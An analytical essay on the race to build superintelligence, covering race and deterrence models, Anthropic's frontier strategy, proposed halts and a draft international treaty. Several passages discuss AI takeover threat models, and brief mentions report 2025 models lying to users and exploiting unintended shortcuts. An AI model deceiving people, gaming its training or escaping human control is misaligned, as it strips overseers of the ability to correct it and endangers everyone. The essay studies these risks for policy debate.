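People who expect a decisive advantage usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's better systems also improve faster. A developer that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead if capability grows exponentially, but its lead widens if capability follows the steeper curve $dx/dt = kx^2$. If the follower on this curve would reach infinite capability in ten years, a leader that starts 10% ahead is still less than twice as capable after eight years, but 11 times as capable after nine.

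Nearly all of the advantage in this example appears in the last year or two, so a theft or a chip shortage at that stage could eliminate it. The leader would also have to turn better AI into weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. New weapon designs also have to go through procurement and manufacturing before they affect a war.

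A company can argue for staying near the front of the race without claiming that it is better to build superintelligence first than to let a rival do so. It may want only to study the most capable systems and to influence rivals and regulators. Its case then depends mainly on how its presence affects the race.

### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that effect with $n$ teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. When $\mu$ is high, capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does.

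Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity towards its rival. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that fears extinction far more than defeat therefore has low enmity in this sense, even if it detests its rival.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won with probability $1/n$ anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

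$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},\qquad \text{risk of disaster}=1-\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and importance of skill | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
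|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=1$ | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=1$ | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. More teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

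More surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, can tell when skimping on safety is worth the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, $e$, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of only 0.3. This gives some support to people who want a careful developer to be well ahead, since a narrow lead leaves room for very few precautions.

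The model can also be used to estimate what a careful laboratory achieves, although Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike. With two teams, $e=1$, $\mu=1$ and no information, the risk is 50%. If a third team joins and behaves as they do, the risk rises to 67%. If the third team instead commits publicly to complete safety, and the others adjust, it wins only about 4% of the time and the risk stays at about 50%. If one of only two teams makes the same commitment, it wins a third of the time and the risk falls from 50% to about 12%, partly because its rival has less need to skimp on safety.

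Real laboratories can reduce risk without winning the race, for example by publishing safety methods that others adopt. They can also stop building, which no team in the model can do because somebody always builds the AI.

### When holding back pays

Suppose that two states can each race or hold back. Winning is worth 10, losing to the rival is worth −10, and nothing changes if neither races. A lone racer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both states equally. If both race, haste raises the risk to 30%, and each is equally likely to win. A lone racer can then expect $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2C$, where $C$ is the cost of a catastrophe. These invented figures give one state the following payoffs:

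| This state | Its rival | $C=20$ | $C=60$ | $C=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | −4 | −12 |
| Holds back | Races | −12 | −20 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −6 | −18 | −30 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is set at 20, the prize outweighs the risk. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 0) or races (−6 rather than −12), but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worthless because each side gains by breaking it.

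At a cost of 60, a state still prefers to race if its rival races, but it prefers to hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each state races only because it fears the other will, and at this cost it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. At a cost of 100, holding back is better even if the rival races. With these figures, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below a cost of 40 and a trust dilemma between 40 and 80.

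Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find similar regions in a model that lets one state be ahead of the other. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The pressure to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard, which has only a small chance of catching up, races. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive to both, because neither can be sure that racing would succeed.

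They argue that states are moving towards restraint because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mainly expert statements and opinion polls, such as one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The model depends on how governments weigh catastrophe against defeat, and polls are indirect evidence of that.

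### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for a national race should expect a trust dilemma. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and derive three dangers from them.

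The first danger is war. If an American project could make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this risk in only three ways:

- China has not grasped what superintelligence would mean, in which case it is not racing and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States hides the project, which is hard to do with enormous data centres.
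- China expects to win the race itself, in which case the race is close and leaves no time for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can no longer keep pace by having spies steal the work have more reason to attack.

Building first also risks losing control of the system. The advantage of being first is likely to be decisive only if capability jumps very quickly, because slow progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene. But a quick jump leaves little time to develop controls, and a system that could defeat every army would threaten its owner if it escaped.

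Even if a state won the race and kept control of its superintelligence, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. This could end democracy in that state, even if the project was meant to defend it.

The link between speed and loss of control is the most convincing part of the argument, because the same jump in capability produces both the advantage and the danger. The argument about war is weaker. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. A government might also race because it expects China to grasp the stakes in five years and wants to finish before then. That motive is coherent, but an openly declared national project would probably alert China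 sooner.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows how much the decision to build depends on trust in the rival. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A state that puts its survival first will therefore build, since 10% is less than 20%. If it thought the chance of China building was below 10%, it would hold back.

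This result depends heavily on equating dominance with extinction. Suppose a Chinese system would also carry a 10% risk of loss of control. Building first is then better only if Chinese dominance would be at least 44% as bad as extinction.

One paper illustrates a trust dilemma by giving each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table prints the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in nine. An agreement could therefore work even with imperfect verification, although real states may not value the outcomes this way.

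Winning would also require a government to succeed at several hard tasks in a row. Barnett and Scher list seven for an American project:

- Keep its lead.
- Keep the technology from terrorists.
- Avoid war.
- Overcome any limits in hardware and software.
- Avoid building a misaligned system.
- Turn its lead into a decisive advantage.
- Prevent a seizure of power at home.

If it had an independent 90% chance at each, it would succeed at all seven 48% of the time. At 80% each, the figure would be 21%.

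### The risk that a race makes tolerable

Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the danger below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, more than 33,000 times Compton's limit, if the alternative was to fall behind.

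Hendrycks and colleagues place the exchange after Germany's defeat, when the pressure of the race had eased. But Oppenheimer first brought the problem to Compton in 1942, when many of the scientists feared that Germany was ahead. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If he held that view during the war, he was unwilling to accept a substantial risk of extinction even in a race against Hitler.

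A race to build superintelligence makes high risks seem reasonable because each competitor compares building it first with a rival doing so, rather than with nobody building it. Each competitor also counts only the risk from its own project, although the risks from all the projects add up.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to make bids for dominance pointless. Each state would threaten to disable any rival AI project that seemed likely to give its owner lasting superiority or to escape its owner's control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter attack by threatening retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to see and hard to protect.

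*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states should not rely on threats alone. It proposes that rivals agree on which responses count as more serious than others, keep large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. It describes the standoff as temporary and argues that the fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept more transparency.

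MAIM needs no treaty, but the threat has to be strong enough to change a state's choice. In the payoff table where a catastrophe is a loss of 20, a lone racer expects to gain 4. Suppose it loses 2 instead if rivals disable its project. Racing still has an expected gain unless the chance of that is greater than two-thirds.

States can only threaten projects they can detect. Barnett and Scher point out that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough to let rival governments watch the projects and interfere with them. That balance may be hard to maintain, especially if better algorithms let a dangerous project run on fewer chips, making it harder to detect.

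States must also believe the threat. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every major power would have to be confident that another power recognised the stakes, would act, and would either succeed or escalate to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The threshold for superintelligence is much vaguer than for a bomb, so leaders would be tempted to believe that a rival had not crossed it. Mowshowitz also doubts that a delay of a few months would achieve much.

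Carrying out the threat could start the war it was meant to prevent. A nuclear-armed rival might mistake a limited attack on a data centre for the start of a larger one. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that states would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. MAIM would therefore be most dangerous during an intelligence explosion, when states would most need it to work. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

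### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic is the clearest test of the corporate argument because the company openly relies on it. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" in a passage that kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter, quotes to mock it. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

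Anthropic's voluntary safety policy once committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* gives the case for such a change, which is that pausing alone would make a developer fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. It also describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

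Dropping the commitments follows from the premise that others will build superintelligence anyway. But the same reasoning would justify any further concession that helped the company keep up. To show that it would ever stop, a company needs to set a limit that doesn't depend on its rivals, and the dropped commitments were limits of that kind.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI. Within the same fortnight, as Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, both also released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. This looks hypocritical, but a sincere player in a trust dilemma would also race while others race and ask everyone to stop together. The companies' conduct alone can't show whether they are sincere, because a player that wanted only to win could publish the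 same papers.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, after three years of research at the two companies. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said both cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. This is one person's judgement, though Coxon had worked at both.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the Center for AI Safety led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The share sale raised more than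 $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

The signatories disagree widely about AI. They include Nate Soares, who wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who, as "Beff Jezos", promotes faster technological progress. Others, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, founded AI companies, so not every signatory is disinterested. The press covered the February decision, so "quietly" is also a questionable word for it.

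The statement's main charge is that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while taking the risks it warns about. That could be true even if Anthropic were more careful than every rival, and the statement doesn't say that any rival is safer. The race argument requires Anthropic only to build more safely than its rivals would, so the charge does little to weaken that claim. It weakens the argument's unstated premise more, because a company that speeds up the race can make the world less safe even if it is the most careful competitor.

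Anthropic had already set out its side in an August risk report, which has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also discusses lapses the report covers, including training directly on misaligned behaviour and letting unrestricted agents work unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Such disclosures help outsiders and could help rivals avoid the same mistakes, but they also show that the careful competitor makes serious errors at its present pace.

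The best evidence for Anthropic's bet would be rivals that became safer because of its example. The trend in 2026 went the other way, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat across the industry. Anthropic's defenders need it to be true that the retreat would have been worse without the company. It might have been, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Anthropic's own decision in February is evidence that its competitors have influenced it at least as much as it has influenced them.

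## The case for refraining, and whether a halt could hold

A developer that stops alone leaves its rivals to carry on, so most people who want to refrain from building superintelligence ask governments to stop all developers at once. They disagree about how long the halt should last and what should end it.

### What advocates of a halt want

The best-known demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". In late July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

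This is a conditional prohibition, so people who want to build superintelligence must first show that the conditions are met. The Institute's open letter of March 2023 had asked only for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Development could then have resumed regardless of what researchers had learned.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names some of the first signers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The signers have different aims. Bengio talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". Both can sign because someone who never wants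 superintelligence can expect the conditions never to be met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signer, says the proposal isn't a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The statement leaves open who would judge whether a consensus exists, and whose public has to agree. There is plainly no such consensus today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. But it's hard to say what survey result would satisfy the condition. The requirement for public agreement would keep the ban in place until the public agreed, even if every expert thought superintelligence safe.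 It therefore addresses Haggstrom's complaint that nobody has asked for the world's consent.

Alongside the statement, the Institute released a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, summarized the results as showing that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people can dislike unregulated development without opposing a race, and some may have had no opinion. The relevant figure is the 64%, which is a clear majority, though the Institute published the poll as part of a campaign.

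Other leading advocates also want a conditional prohibition. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would end once researchers had learned to align superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Support for relinquishment is rarer. The closest example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the ban as permanent.

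### The argument that everyone would die

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Developers train AI instead of designing it, so they cannot choose its goals precisely.
2. A superintelligence made this way would pursue goals that its makers did not intend.
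3. Its pursuit of those goals would kill everyone.
4. People could not stop it.
5. Developers would not get a second attempt.

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can edit the faulty line. In AI training, an automated process adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the outputs score well, and nobody can edit those weights by hand to install a particular goal. Control may not require understanding the weights. Breeders produced gentle dogs long before anyone knew about genes, and companies train models to be helpful in a similar way. Training clearly shapes how a model behaves, but so far not reliably. Scher and colleagues point out that the models of 2025 still lied to users and exploited unintended shortcuts, despite their developers' best efforts.

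The second premise is that the resulting goals would be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but it left them with a taste for sweetness, and they later invented calorie-free sweeteners. Critics answer that today's models mostly do what people ask, and that their failures look more like clumsy obedience than alien goals. Defenders reply that a weak system has little to gain by disobeying, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with more power. This may be true, but it makes the premise hard to test, because bad behaviour then counts as evidence for it while good behaviour barely counts against it. Consistently good behaviour in many unfamiliar situations should reduce confidence in the premise at least somewhat.

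Bostrom doubts the third premise. He thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, because one that cared about people even slightly could keep them alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. Scher and colleagues say it might still kill them, either deliberately, to prevent them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals unrelated to human survival. But a slight concern for people might rule out the side effect, and disarming them would remove the threat of a rival without killing anyone. Extinction is therefore less certain than loss of control. If there is an 80% chance that a superintelligence takes over, and half of such takeovers would spare humanity, there is a 40% chance of extinction and a 40% chance that people survive but have no further say in their future.

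Yudkowsky and Soares support the fourth premise with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing a champion program can't predict its moves, but can confidently predict losing. One objection is that, unlike the beginner, people would start with a large advantage, since they would have all the factories and armies and could have other AI systems on their side. Scher and colleagues respond that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour attackers, and that even where defence eventually wins, it may come too late. Defending AI systems could also have the same faults as the attacking one if they were trained by the same methods. The objection is persuasive for an AI slightly more capable than a person, but much less so for one that outperforms large organisations at nearly everything.

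The fifth premise most divides people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. The main objection is that AI improves in steps, so developers can use each model to prepare for the next. Some companies also hope to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones may already be misaligned. People might still get useful work out of a misaligned system under close control, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of this. The objection therefore depends on there being a level of capability at which AI can solve alignment but cannot yet do irreparable harm. Nobody has shown whether such a level exists.

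If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 33%. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would need to be about 99% confident in every premise. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence in the third or the fifth.

### The weaker argument

A 33% chance of extinction would still be an excellent reason not to build superintelligence. People who reject much of the book can support a halt if they believe the risk is substantial and the loss would be permanent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and in 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Governments already require industries such as nuclear to have strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer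 people.

The argument also relies on the fact that a world that waits can still build superintelligence later, whereas building an unsafe one can't be undone. But people will die during the wait, and those deaths have to be counted. A 10% risk to 8.2 billion people is equivalent to 820 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of deaths from all causes at the current rate. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a halt of up to 13 years would save lives on balance, provided it eliminated the whole risk. With a 25% risk, the limit would be 33 years. Under Bostrom's timing model, the limit for a 10% risk would be only about four years, because the model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, roughly three times the current rate. A halt of many decades is hard to justify at a 10% risk unless future generations count too.

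The estimates are weak evidence because they come from surveys and interviews, not from a tested model. "Catastrophic" can also mean something well short of extinction. But the estimates show that informed people, including some who run AI companies, can't rule the danger out.

This argument supports a conditional prohibition better than relinquishment, because the reason for the ban gets weaker as the risk falls. It also supports a halt only if the halt works. If the work moved to less careful developers, the risk could rise.

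### How an international halt would work

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have written the most detailed public proposal, a full draft treaty with commentary. They wrote it with the AI of mid-2025 in mind and describe their numbers as best guesses.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without binding anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two would therefore form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Each member could veto decisions. A technical body would run the system day to day. If it saw a security risk, its director could tighten the limits immediately,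 but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could accept inspections through a side agreement, as it already does for nuclear facilities.

The main limits apply to training computation, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ operations | No approval or monitoring |
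| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Further training of older models, above $10^{23}$ | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. Their upper limit is lower than what some developers have already used. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could grant exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

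To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Members would register the location, type and number of these chips, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors confirmed their destruction. The coalition would also monitor new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

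Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a declared task to confirm it gave the declared result. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

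The draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think it unavoidable. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for training by about two-thirds each year, a model that needs $10^{24}$ operations when the treaty starts would need fewer than $10^{22}$ after a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the training run. After five years, an unregistered set of 16 H100s could train in three days a model that would have taken it two years at the start.

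Each state would penalise prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. They would respond to a forbidden project with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then act to disrupt it. Disrupting a project carries the same risk of war as the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues favour.

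The halt, which might last decades, would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions to negotiation, but suggest years of demonstrated success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development.

### Whether inspectors would catch a cheat

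Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could find those with 10,000 or more H100 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

A secret project only has to stay hidden until it succeeds. If there is a 30% chance of detecting it each year, a project that needs five years will escape detection 17% of the time, but one that needs a single year will escape 70% of the time. Verification therefore depends as much on keeping secret projects slow as on finding them. This is another reason for the limits on research, which are also the hardest part to verify, because a few people improving an algorithm look like any other programmers, whereas a data centre can be found from its electricity use.

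A country could also openly withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips running so people can still use present AI, but a state that withdrew might then be able to restart quickly. Destroying the chips and their factories would force such a state to spend perhaps a decade or more rebuilding, but people would lose most of what AI now does for them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and North Korea left. A treaty on superintelligence has little room for such exceptions, and one with the same record might have failed completely.

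Scher and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their proposal. There was no political will for such an agreement when they wrote, so they also propose a staged version that starts with transparency and lets governments prepare for a halt before deciding on one. Secure ways to monitor chips remotely would take another two to five years to develop, and inspectors would have to work on site until then. The coalition might fail to stop covert state projects, and most of the scheme would fail if someone developed a new kind of AI that needed few chips.

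The treaty's most serious gap, which has grown since 2025, is that it controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once such models existed, a halt would need more invasive controls over how people use AI. Models that can rewrite a 500,000-line program in under two weeks are much closer to that point, if they haven't passed it. The upper limit on training has also become looser in effect, though the number is unchanged. If algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, a run of $10^{24}$ operations in December 2026 would produce a model about as capable as a run of $4 \times 10^{24}$ did in August 2025. A treaty signed now would need lower limits and stricter rules than the published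 draft.

### How a halt could backfire

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of halt. A frontrunner can use up its lead by taking extra precautions until a rival catches up. A government can impose a moratorium within its own country. Or states can agree on an international prohibition. He also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could do harm. Five of the most important apply to the three kinds of halt roughly as follows:

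| Danger | Frontrunner uses up its lead | National moratorium | International prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes too early | Small, since the developer picks the moment | Large | Large |
| Work continues in secret or in the military | Rivals continue openly | Large if the military is exempt | Depends on verification |
| Overhang | Small, since it lasts months | Large if only training stops | Small if research and chip growth stop too |
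| A strong enforcement apparatus | None | Moderate | Large |
| It never ends | Ends when a rival catches up | Possible | Most likely |

If a halt comes years before AI is dangerous, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to halt again when it matters. This is another reason Bostrom wants any pause to come late. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and because chips become harder to track as they spread. The disagreement is largely about whether a company could keep a dangerous system in its laboratory and study it safely. A late pause would achieve more per year of delay if the company could do this, but might not come soon enough if the system could escape or be stolen.

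A national moratorium that exempted the armed forces could move AI development into secret military programmes, with less oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. The obvious remedy is to bind governments as well as companies, as Scher and colleagues propose, but their draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a state would be most likely to cheat. An international ban also gives each party a reason to suspect the others, and false accusations could cause a conflict even if everyone complied.

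Overhang is the unused hardware and methods that build up while training is on hold. If a three-year halt stopped only large training runs and effective computing power kept growing about tenfold a year, developers could use about a thousand times as much when it ended, and AI might advance more abruptly than if they had never stopped. If algorithms did not improve, but chips improved 1.5-fold and spending on them grew 2.5-fold each year, the increase would be about 50-fold ($3.75^3$). Scher and colleagues' draft bans research into better algorithms and chips and lets the Council cap chip production, so much less would build up. The coalition could also raise the training limit tenfold each year after the halt, which would spread even a thousandfold increase over three years. Overhang is therefore a good argument against a halt that covers only training, but a weak one if the halt also covers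 research and chips.

Strict enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but they think the default is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They also note that American regulators already station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. That comparison works for data centres but less well for the system's interviews and employment checks, which would follow people. Enforcement stays tolerable only while dangerous training needs a lot of hardware. If algorithms improved so much that home computers became dangerous, enforcement would have to extend into homes, which Scher and colleagues themselves call morally undesirable.

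Finally, a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors may feel the same way. Clear conditions for ending the halt would help, but somebody has to judge whether they have been met. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council can act only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limits indefinitely. The other could leave the agreement, which would prevent a permanent ban but might restart the race.

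Bostrom suggests that campaigning for a halt could be dangerous even if the campaign fails. If people call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to warnings. Leading companies might unite in their own defense and sideline their safety researchers. He allows that a failed campaign could also do good, for instance by persuading governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative. He doesn't estimate how likely any of the dangers is.

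### The autumn of 2026

On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports. None of them proposed to stop. Sam Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. Dario Amodei published the most detailed plan, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the possible international agreements in it, from easiest to hardest:

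- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself
- a full "pause", in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development

Even this "pause" would be looser than Scher and colleagues' treaty. Amodei argues that a speed limit would greatly improve safety while giving up little strategic advantage. That is plausible if rivals slow down by the same amount, but they would need a way to check that the others had done so. Anthropic and OpenAI immediately committed only to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which lets evaluators report what a company is doing but not make it slow down.

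Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the plan would let a few powerful laboratories in one country set the rules for everyone. Sandra Wachter, who studies regulation at Oxford, called the necessary coordination between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders also resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

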